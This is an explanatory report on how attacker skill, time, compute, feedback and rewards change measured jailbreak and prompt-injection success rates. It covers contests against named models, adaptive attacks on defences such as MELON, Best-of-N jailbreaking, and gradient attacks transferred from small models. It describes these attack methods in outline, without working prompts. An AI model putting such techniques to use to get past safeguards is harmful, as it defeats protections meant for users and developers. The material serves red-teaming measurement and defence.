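# How attacker incentives and effort shape measured robustness in AI red teaming

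## What a robustness figure measures

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Companies, government institutes and academics mostly test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. They tend to report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of attacks, or of targets, for which the attacker achieved their goal. Readers take a low percentage as a sign that the system is robust.

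That percentage can change a lot even when the system stays the same. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the same defence on a sample of the benchmark's tasks, using a program that kept rewriting its attacks based on what had failed. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They retested twelve defences in all, and most did about as badly.

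A robustness figure depends on both the system and whoever attacked it. Changing the attack can even change how systems rank. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 AI models. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts. The organisers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, unaltered, against every model. In the replay, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% on Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust both times, so the system matters too. Most of the models had faced a similar number of people in the contest (130 to 160), and the organisers found no clear link between that number and the success rate. Figures from the same contest are much easier to compare than figures from different contests.

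Older research on image classifiers had less trouble here because it had agreed on what the attacker could do. For instance, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, so figures measured under that limit at least covered the same set of allowed changes. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no such limit. Any text may be an attack, people still find stronger attacks than programs do, and whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so the system, as well as the attacker, can change between two tests.

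### The terms, with a bookshop

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot recommends detective novels and must never reveal an ending. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. The shop might train the chatbot to refuse requests for endings, and use a second model to read each reply and block any that names a murderer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. This would include an employee spending a morning trying to get the chatbot to reveal endings.

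A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is meant to keep the endings of novels secret, and a customer finds a wording that makes it reveal one. If the same wording works for nearly every novel in the shop, she has a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that works on most of the forbidden requests in a domain. A universal jailbreak is worse for the shop because it exposes nearly all the endings instead of one.

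In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads to make it act against the user's wishes. For example, a publisher might hide an instruction in a page of reviews for any chatbot to praise the publisher's own titles, so that a customer who asks for an honest recommendation gets a sales pitch instead.

A static attack is fixed in advance and doesn't change in response to the defence, such as fifty trick questions copied from last year's test of another shop's chatbot. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence. For example, a tester who learns that a second model is looking for murderers' names rewrites her questions accordingly. Her attack budget is the limit on the queries, computation, hours or money she may use, such as 200 questions and one afternoon. If the chatbot first reveals an ending at question 140, that is her time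 to first break. If it reveals none by the end of the afternoon, she has a null result, which shows only that 200 questions from her were not enough. Nasr and colleagues hold that no empirical test can prove a defence robust, even when it fails to prove the defence broken.

The shop could also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under stated rules. It might offer £50 for each ending that a customer extracts and reports privately. Before doing any of this, it would help to write down a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what skill, access and resources they have. The bookshop's attacker is probably an impatient reader with an ordinary account, no technical training and a free evening.

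Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the threat model a mathematical form. Theirs has three parts:

- a rule *s* that settles whether a given reply to a given request counts as a success;
- a distribution *D* over the requests that attackers might make;
- conditions *C*, meaning the constraints, resources and information under which the attacker works.

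The ASR a tester reports estimates the probability of success given *s*, *D* and *C* together. If the tester changes *C*, the ASR estimates a different quantity, and a larger sample does not correct for this. The paper likens this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

### Three things called a success rate

Suppose the bookshop holds a contest in which 100 people get 50 messages each to extract the endings of 20 novels that the chatbot is meant to keep secret. Ninety-six of them extract nothing. Three extract the ending of the same easy novel, each with one successful message. The last entrant has experience with this kind of attack. She finds a wording that works and extracts the endings of seven other novels, with 22 of her 50 messages succeeding.

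The shop can now report that 0.5% of attempts succeeded, that attackers extracted the endings of 40% of the novels, or that at least one person beat the chatbot. All three statements are true, and people use the phrase "success rate" for each, but the three measures change quite differently when the mix of attackers changes.

| Who takes part | Share of attempts that succeed | Share of novels broken at least once | Did anyone succeed? |
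|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 entrants | 0.5% (25 of 5,000) | 40% (8 of 20) | Yes |
| The same 100, plus 100 beginners who all fail | 0.25% (25 of 10,000) | 40% (8 of 20) | Yes |
| 99 entrants, without the experienced one | 0.06% (3 of 4,950) | 5% (1 of 20) | Yes |
| Only the 96 who got nowhere | 0% (0 of 4,800) | 0% (0 of 20) | No |

Adding a crowd of beginners can halve the share of attempts that succeed, which makes the chatbot look twice as safe when it is no safer than before. The share of novels for which at least one attempt succeeded cannot fall when more people join, but it depends heavily on whether one particular person took part.

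The most useful figure depends on the harm. An agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day will meet prompt injections at some rate, so the share of attempts that succeed is the natural place to start, though Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low rate adds up at that scale. For a universal jailbreak that its finder may post online, whether anyone found one matters more than the share of attempts that succeeded.

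Their contest shows the same divergence with real models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts, yet entrants beat it at least once on 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts, and entrants beat it on all 37 scenarios. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, but just under three times as vulnerable when measured by the share of scenarios. If the measure is whether anyone succeeded at all, the two models were equally vulnerable. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest in which about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Entrants nevertheless got all 22 models to commit every type of violation on the list.

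An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, entrants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 tries and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divided by tries, while Nasr and colleagues divided by submissions in their own contest.

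For automated attacks, the usual figure is the share of tasks, rather than attempts, that succeed, so it depends on how many tries each task got. Chouldechova and colleagues analyze a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 replies to each request and kept the best, while the rival had drawn one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed a ranking by changing the settings. On the Vicuna model, one attack led another by 64% to 32% under the original settings. When they allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the leader fell behind, 16% to 66%. The change also cut the leader's parallel searches from five to one, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the number of replies alone.

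A robustness figure also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack at 96% when they counted any reply without a stock phrase of refusal, and at 2.7% when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English. A judge can also distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from either. If the judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and missed successes on the other, the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%.

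### What differs between attackers

Seven things about the attacker do most of the work in the evidence on red teaming.

| Variable | What it covers | Can a tester set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experience with models, with attacks and with the subject matter | Only by choosing whom to recruit |
| Time | Hours or days of work | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Computation | Queries to the target, and processing power for automated search | Yes |
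| Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker knows of the safeguards and can see of the model's workings | Yes |
| Feedback | What the attacker learns from a failed attempt | Yes |
| Reward | Pay, prizes, reputation, or the value of the thing stolen | Partly: pay and prizes, but not the gains from a real crime |
| Penalty | What failure or discovery costs, such as a closed account or prosecution | Hardly |

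Hardware certifiers have scored attackers on a similar list for years. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) has evaluators add up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment. They score finding an attack separately from repeating it, which may take little work once somebody has published a script. Guidance from ENISA (2025), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, uses the same headings. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, give the scales for the general method of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. An attack earns 1 point if it takes under a week and 19 if more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of several kinds of expert.

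The scheme also sets how much the tester must know. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), an evaluator at the two lowest levels of vulnerability analysis need only know what security mailing lists and public bulletins contain. At the three higher levels, the evaluator must also search conference proceedings and university theses. AI testing has no equivalent rule in common use. The scheme's factors measure what an attack requires, but they don't cover feedback, reward or penalty, so they don't account for why anyone would attempt it.

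Skill is very uneven, even among volunteers. Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and found five main groups. Four of the groups, including one that worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios, each came entirely from a single entrant. If those four people had not taken part, the models would have looked more robust.

The time and computation allowed for red teaming vary widely. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, arguing that a defence was never secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. That assumption is reasonable for testing whether a defence can be broken at all,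 but it doesn't establish how much time and computation an attacker needs, which matters to someone facing attackers with limited resources.

Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker in one of their tests. The defence, MELON, relies on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. Their search program succeeded against it 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information. When they attacked filters that screen a model's inputs, the program also received the filter's own confidence score after each try, which few real attackers would have.

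Rewards shape what people look for as well as how hard they look. Zou and colleagues split $171,800 among prizes for the most breaks, for speed and for being first. Nasr and colleagues' contest paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so entrants had good reason to keep working on challenges they had already beaten, and the count of successes partly reflects that rule. These contests carry almost no penalties. An entrant who fails loses some time, whereas someone attacking a live service may lose the account or worse, and no contest can reproduce that risk very well.

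Published results usually omit some details of attackers' incentives and effort. They tend to include the number of attempts and the prize money, because platforms log attempts and advertise prizes. Testers' skill and hours worked are harder to recover, and some of the exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues state no expertise requirement. Some reports publish testers' instructions in full, others deliberately withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without giving any instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that every paper state its limit on replies, number of parallel searches, stopping rule, calls to other models and access to the target. This would supply much of the missing information about automated attacks.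 For human testers, the equivalent would be to report hours, experience, pay and instructions.

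## Models of attacker effort and reward

Cryptographers have long measured security as an amount of work. The work factor of a cipher is the effort an attacker needs to break it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a version called *security strength*, which is the number of operations needed to break the cipher. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing one every ten seconds would get through them all in 53 days, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. So the same work factor can be enough against one attacker but not another. By contrast, a cipher with a strength of 112 bits takes about 2¹¹² operations to break. At a trillion operations a second, that would take roughly 160 trillion years, so the attacker's pay makes no practical difference.

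These calculations work because the attacker has a known list of keys and no better method than trying them one by one. Nobody can list the texts that might make a chatbot misbehave, and an attacker's next idea might work at once, so anyone who wants a work factor for such a system has to measure it using attackers. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed doing this for whole information systems at the start of the 2000s. A course page from Bellevue University quotes their hypothesis that "adversary work factor" can be measured, and compares it with the ratings for safes, which state how long a safe must withstand a burglar. The result depends on who is attacking. Kewley and Bouchard (2001) describe security experiments by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which the red team usually stood in for a well-resourced adversary such as a foreign state. A work factor measured with such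 a team would badly understate how long an amateur with few resources needs. More recently, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applied the work factor to language models by counting the computation each attack uses.

### Effort in place of time

Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it will probably run before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted a similar measure for security, and found that time was the wrong variable. A system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. They used the attacker's effort instead, a quantity meant to combine money, hours, experience and ability. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

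R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it survives an attacker who spends effort *e*. The measure even covers attacks that take no time. A bribe is over in a moment, but a larger one has a better chance of working.

The owner of a system usually wants to know whether anyone will break in this year. That depends on how likely a given amount of effort is to produce a breach, and on how much effort attackers will spend during the year. Littlewood and colleagues modelled only the first, partly because the second varies so much between settings. The same distinction applies to red teaming. A chatbot could get the same test results in a bookshop and in a bank, but go far longer without a breach in the bookshop because attackers would spend less effort on it there.

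They also treated the attacker's reward separately, because it determines whether she bothers to attack. The reward might be money, revenge, satisfaction or curiosity, and it can be negative if she gets caught. Her gain may differ from the owner's loss. She can also gain from failed attempts. If a system has 1,000 equally likely passwords, she should expect to need about 500 guesses. After 900 wrong guesses, she should expect to need only about 50 more, and she could sell her list of wrong guesses to someone else. A tester who reports only successes omits this progress.

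*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an attempt to measure attacker effort in practice. Thirteen computing students spent seven weeks attacking a network of 22 workstations at a Swedish university while other people kept using it. The students were to receive a fixed payment whether or not they broke in, provided they obeyed the rules and filled in their reports. There was also a prize for success. To make the students behave like real attackers, the researchers let them believe there was a points scheme that mirrored real rewards, although nobody had devised one yet.

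Almost half of the reports arrived in the first few days. By early March the students were doing so little that the researchers announced a closing date to get them working again. The flat fee may be part of the reason, since students earned nothing more for extra hours, though they also had exams coming up. Effort was hard to record, even with 13 volunteers filling in forms. They filed 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, but Olovsson and colleagues put little weight on these totals because some students counted as one attack what others counted as two, and some work went unreported. The system's logs were not a reliable measure of effort either. They held more than 73,000 commands from the attackers, but programs had issued most of them, and some of the work took place on other computers. The researchers had chosen students of similar ability so that they would not have to measure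 expertise.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) draws on intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. In the first, attackers are learning and rarely succeed. In the second, they use standard attacks and succeed much more often. In the third, they have run out of standard attacks and have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

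During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour was the same however long it had been since the last one. The simplest reliability formulas require this condition. The result gives some support for using them, but the attackers were students and it covers only one of the three phases. A company that gives beginners an afternoon with its chatbot may see only the learning phase.

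### Repeated attempts

The simplest model of persistence gives every attempt the same chance of success, *p*, whatever happened before. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against someone willing to make 100.

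A real chatbot, however, might be fairly easy to talk into fulfilling one forbidden request and almost impossible to talk into fulfilling another. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) let *p* vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the mean is still 1%, but half of the requests have a success chance below 0.5%, and about one in 40 has a success chance above 5%.

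To find the share of requests that survive *N* attempts each, multiply together the *N* fractions

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

For 100 attempts, the product runs from 49.5/50 to 148.5/149 and equals 57%, so the attacker succeeds on 43% of requests instead of 63%. The attacker succeeds on the easy requests early, so the remaining ones are harder. Among requests that survive 100 attempts, the average chance of success on the next attempt is 0.33%, a third of what it was at the start.

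The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. In the last column, every attempt succeeds on 1% of requests and none succeed on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 1% always, 99% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once cannot distinguish these three systems, however many requests she tries, because single attempts measure only the average success rate. Even with ten attempts per request, the overall success rates of the first two systems differ by less than one percentage point. But to succeed on 90% of requests, an attacker would need about 230 attempts per request against the first system and about 4,900 against the second. Against the third, no number of attempts would be enough. Small samples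 also add noise. If the true success rate is 1%, a tester who tries 100 requests once each has a 37% chance of seeing no successes.

The number of attempts can also change which system ranks as more robust. If attacks always succeed on 2% of requests to a system and never on the rest, that system looks twice as weak as the first system in the table after one attempt per request, but far stronger after a hundred. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with one attempt per request was ahead by the fifteenth.

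They show that, for large *N*, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). When α is 0.5, an attacker has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the number of survivors. If every request instead had a 1% chance of yielding on each attempt, every 69 additional attempts would halve the number of survivors. A tester who wants to extrapolate therefore needs to know α, which she can estimate by repeating the attack on each request and measuring how much the success rate varies between requests. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts on each gave nearly as good an estimate as 1,000. On real models, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

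That is a large improvement for a modest amount of work, but the fitted numbers are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. The method also assumes that attempts on a given request are independent, so it suits a program that repeats the same randomized attack much better than a person who studies each refusal and tries something new.

### What hours without a break show

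Now take a red team that has worked for *n* hours and found nothing. If breaks come at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of *n* hours without one is e^(−λn). A rate that makes this chance less than 5% is hard to believe in after a null result. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper bound on the break rate is the highest rate at which a team would still see no breaks one time in twenty. For 100 hours of attacks without a break, the bound is 0.03 breaks per hour, or one every 33 hours. The team therefore cannot rule out that similar attackers would get through every 33 hours on average, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

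If attackers of the same kind spend 10,000 hours on the system once it is in use, a rate of 0.03 breaks per hour allows for 300 breaks. To lower the bound to one expected break over those 10,000 hours, the team would need 30,000 hours of testing without finding a break, which is about a year's work for 15 people.

These models assume that hours are interchangeable. Littlewood and colleagues used the same formula for a group of attackers, adding up everyone's effort, and called the approach very naive. It treats a hundred people who each spend one hour as being as good a test as one person who spends a hundred hours. But if a person needs to spend 20 hours getting to know the system to find the flaw, none of the hundred people will find it.

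Differences in attacker skill can make the bound similarly misleading. Suppose beginners who had no chance of success put in 90 of the red team's 100 hours, and an expert put in the other ten. The team then has only ten hours of evidence about attackers like the expert, so the bound for them rises from 0.03 to 0.3 breaks per hour, or one every three hours and twenty minutes. Readers can't tell this from a report that gives only the total of 100 hours.

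Testers' hours aren't independent either. If ten people each spend ten hours working through the same published attacks in exactly the same way, nine of them add nothing, and the bound is again 0.3. Real teams will fall somewhere between that and full independence. Littlewood and colleagues expected different attackers to have similar views about what was worth trying. They also thought it too simple to assume that one person's attempts are independent, since she won't repeat an attack that has just failed.

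The rate is unlikely to stay constant either. Attackers probably try their best ideas first, which makes the rate fall over time, so the 3/n bound overstates the risk in later hours. But attackers also learn from failure, which makes the rate rise, so the bound can greatly understate the risk from someone who keeps going. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that the two tendencies might roughly cancel out, and left the question to experiment. The phases that Jonsson and Olovsson describe would give a rate that first rises and then falls, in which case a short test by newcomers would understate the risk. Attackers may also come up with methods that nobody had thought of at the time of the test, and no amount of earlier testing covers those.

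Finally, the formula includes only the breaks that somebody notices. Littlewood and colleagues imagined an all-knowing observer who sees every breach, including those that both the owner and the attacker miss. They advised an owner who was too optimistic in testing to assume that they are also too optimistic about the system in use.

### Putting a price on a break

Effort is easier to compare between people when it is measured in money rather than hours. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He proposed finding this cost by offering rewards.

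If a company offers $5,000 for a way into a system and somebody sells it one, the cost to break the system is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same flaw at that price. To get a lower bound, the company offers $5,000 for every distinct flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. This null result implies that the cost to break is now at least $5,000, because anyone who could find another flaw for less would have done so and taken the money.

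The company doesn't know in advance what to offer, and a high reward could mean overpaying for many flaws. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply would like to wait for a higher reward, but if she waits too long, the tester with the next lowest cost will claim it. Schechter treated the resulting price as a measure of the product's quality. In *Bug Auctions* (2004), Ozment argued that the scheme is an auction and used auction theory to improve its design.

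The upper bound is more reliable because it is based on an actual sale. The lower bound holds only if everyone capable of finding a flaw has heard of the offer, has had time to respond, and prefers the money to any other use of the flaw. Repairs must also work, because reports will never stop if a jailbreak comes back in slightly different words after each repair.

Comparing the cost of a break with the value of what the system protects can also mislead if the attacker can reuse the break. Schechter notes in a footnote that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is not strong enough to guard $100 if the thief can spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak is such a case, since whoever pays to find it can use it repeatedly.

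### When a tester stops

Rewards work only if they persuade people to spend time on the task. A paid tester has reason to continue as long as the expected reward from further work exceeds what she could earn elsewhere in that time. If she has a 5% chance of winning a $15,000 prize, her expected reward is $750. If she could earn $100 an hour doing something else, the attempt is worthwhile only if it takes less than seven and a half hours. To be worth her time, each hour has to add at least two-thirds of a percentage point to her chance of winning.

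The attacker lowers her estimate of success as she fails. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she can break the system at all and that, if she can, each hour has a 2% chance of success. Her first hour then has a 1% chance of winning $15,000, which is worth $150, so she starts. Each failed hour makes her more doubtful, and after 35 of them the next hour is worth only $99, so she stops. For a $30,000 prize, she would have continued for 80 hours. Her chance of breaking the system is 25% with the smaller prize and 40% with the larger one, although the system and her skill are the same.

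The calculation is different for an attacker who is still learning. Her next hour may have almost no chance of success but make the following fifty more productive, so she has to weigh the project as a whole. If the whole project doesn't pay, she will stick to attacks she already knows. Small prizes therefore probably attract mostly standard attacks, and if few of them work, a developer could mistake that for robustness.

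Rivals lower the value of a prize that goes only to the first finder, but by how much depends on whether they would all find the same flaw. Add four equally able testers to the $15,000 contest, each with a 5% chance of finding a break:

- If their chances are independent, somebody succeeds 22.6% of the time, and each tester wins a fifth of that, or 4.5%. Her chance is worth $679, enough for 6.8 hours, so the rivals hardly matter.
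- If there is a 5% chance that the system has a flaw, and all five would find it, each tester's chance of being first is 1%. That is worth $150, or an hour and a half.

In the second case, the five together would work at most seven and a half hours, the same as one tester working alone. A developer who counted entrants would think the system had faced five times as much scrutiny.

A criminal uses the same rule with different numbers. Suppose a fraudster would use a jailbreak to take $300 from each of 500 victims, for a total of $150,000, ten times the prize. At the same 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth $7,500. If he also expects a 2% chance of being prosecuted and would pay $100,000 to avoid the penalty, the value falls to $5,500. If his time is worth $20 an hour, he can justify spending up to 275 hours, compared with the tester's seven and a half. But if another model will write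 the same messages without a jailbreak, breaking this one is worth nothing to him.

The rule is harder to apply to people who want to cause harm for a cause or out of revenge. They may care little about their time or about being caught, so they can go on long after any paid tester would have stopped. But motivation doesn't give them skill, and if they have no chance of success in any given hour, a thousand hours won't help. The attackers to worry about are both skilled and determined. If they find a flaw, they may refuse to sell it at any price, so a bounty that draws no reports is weak evidence that they have found nothing.

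## Experiments that vary the attacker's computing budget

A program is the easiest attacker to study because researchers can keep the model, the requests and the attack method the same and change only how much computation the program may use.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) varies the attacker's computing budget using a very simple attack. A program repeatedly sends a model the same harmful request, with small random changes, until the model complies or the program has used up its *N* attempts. The changes don't depend on earlier refusals. The experiments used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing safeguards, and people checked every reply that an automated judge had marked as harmful.

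When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, with no changes, it complied with 0.6% of the requests. With 100 altered attempts per request, the program succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with 10,000, on 78%. A run of up to 100 attempts per request against OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests, or about 11 cents per success. Later attempts were much less productive. On the Claude and GPT models, the first 100 attempts produced 53% to 71% of the successes that 10,000 attempts did.

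Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. A curve of this kind through the two figures for Claude, 41% and 78%, has *b* = 0.28. It passes through 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. The researchers used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at the end of much longer runs, and their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They tended to be too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

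*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success speeds up at very large *N*, which the paper attributes to the small number of requests in the datasets. This is plausible because once an attack has succeeded on all but the hardest few of 159 requests, the rest of the curve depends on those few, and a formula fitted to the earlier results may not describe them.

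The number of attempts also means little unless the attempts differ. If a program sends identical text to a model that always gives the same reply, 10,000 attempts are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that the attempts were different. Hughes and colleagues found that, with 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, altered requests succeeded 22 times as often as plain repetition.

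### How many attempts an attacker needs

Running 10,000 attempts on every request is slow, so Feng and colleagues estimate the result from a small sample. To fit their Beta model, they try each request *n* times, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. The baseline they compare it with uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It therefore assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it underestimates success at 1,000 attempts.

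They then start from the success rate they observed after *n* attempts per request, and project it forward to *N*:

ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 100 attempts per request succeed on 60% of requests, and α is 0.5. With 1,600 attempts, 16 times as many, the share of requests that resist every attempt falls by a factor of √16 = 4, from 40% to 10%. The predicted success rate is therefore 90%.

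Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The worst prediction was 82.5%, where the true figure was 88.6%. The predictions were more often too low than too high, which is the more dangerous error for a developer. The Beta curve failed the statistical checks in three of the twelve combinations, though the predictions there were still fairly good.

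The same formula can be turned around to give the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate τ, which they call Budget@τ:

Budget@τ = n × ((1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

In the example above, Budget@90% is 1,600 attempts per request and Budget@95% is 6,400. These budgets are easier to use than a success rate because a developer can compare them with the number of attempts an attacker could make. But they are also more sensitive to α. If α were 0.4 instead of 0.5, Budget@90% would double to 3,200.

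In three tests with a target of 95%, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict budgets of 466, 382 and 197. The true budgets were 484, 320 and 223. These are good predictions, but none of the true budgets was more than two and a half times the 200 attempts already observed. A developer with a strong safeguard would have to extrapolate much further.

### Counting computation

An attempt can be anything from a single message to a long search on expensive hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication, and report them in trillions (TFLOPs). Running a model over some text takes about

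2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes. The researchers compared three attacks:

- The template attack puts the request into a ready-made wording, chosen at random. Each round costs one reply from the target, typically around 250 tokens, and the judge's reading of it, around 2,000 tokens.
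- The rewriting attack also uses a second model, which reads the target's last reply and rewrites the request. Each round costs the same as a template round plus the second model's work.
- The gradient attack uses the target's internal workings to search for text that makes it more likely to comply. Each round costs the equivalent of 131 passes over about 100 tokens, plus the reply and the judge's reading.

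If the target and the judge are the same size, a template round uses as much compute as running one of them over 2,250 tokens. A gradient round uses about seven times as much, equivalent to 15,350 tokens.

To draw a risk-compute curve, the researchers run an attack for up to ten rounds per request, stopping as soon as it succeeds. For each limit on the number of rounds, they plot the average computation spent per request against the share of requests broken within that limit. The compute to 50% risk is the average computation per request at which the curve first reaches half of the requests. The table gives this amount in TFLOPs for HarmBench, with the share of requests broken after ten rounds in brackets.

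| Model | Template | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before further training | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after fine-tuning on example answers | 52.4 (50%) | never (42%) | never (31%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after preference training | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521.2 (52%) |
| Tulu3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
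| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 (98%) | 33.9 (97%) | 173.7 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | never (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

Tulu3 is an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. For the final copy, reaching 50% risk takes 25.7 TFLOPs with the template attack and 503.6 with the gradient attack, almost 20 times as much. Each round of the gradient attack uses about seven times as much compute, and the attack also needs more rounds. A real attacker would choose the attack that needs less compute, so a developer who published only the 503.6 figure would make the model look much harder to break than it is. The final copy was also easier to break than the copy released after fine-tuning, under all three attacks.

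Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% and barely affected the template attack, but it raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used hostile requests in ordinary language, while gradient searches produce text that looks nothing like them. Even under the rewriting attack, the safety-trained model did better than the original only when the attacker had more computation, and did worse when the attacker had little.

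Larger Qwen2.5 models took much more computation to break with gradients, partly because larger models take more arithmetic to run. An attacker can also do the search on a smaller model. Gradient attacks developed on the 0.5B model succeeded on 15% of requests when sent to Qwen3-8B, and further searching didn't help.

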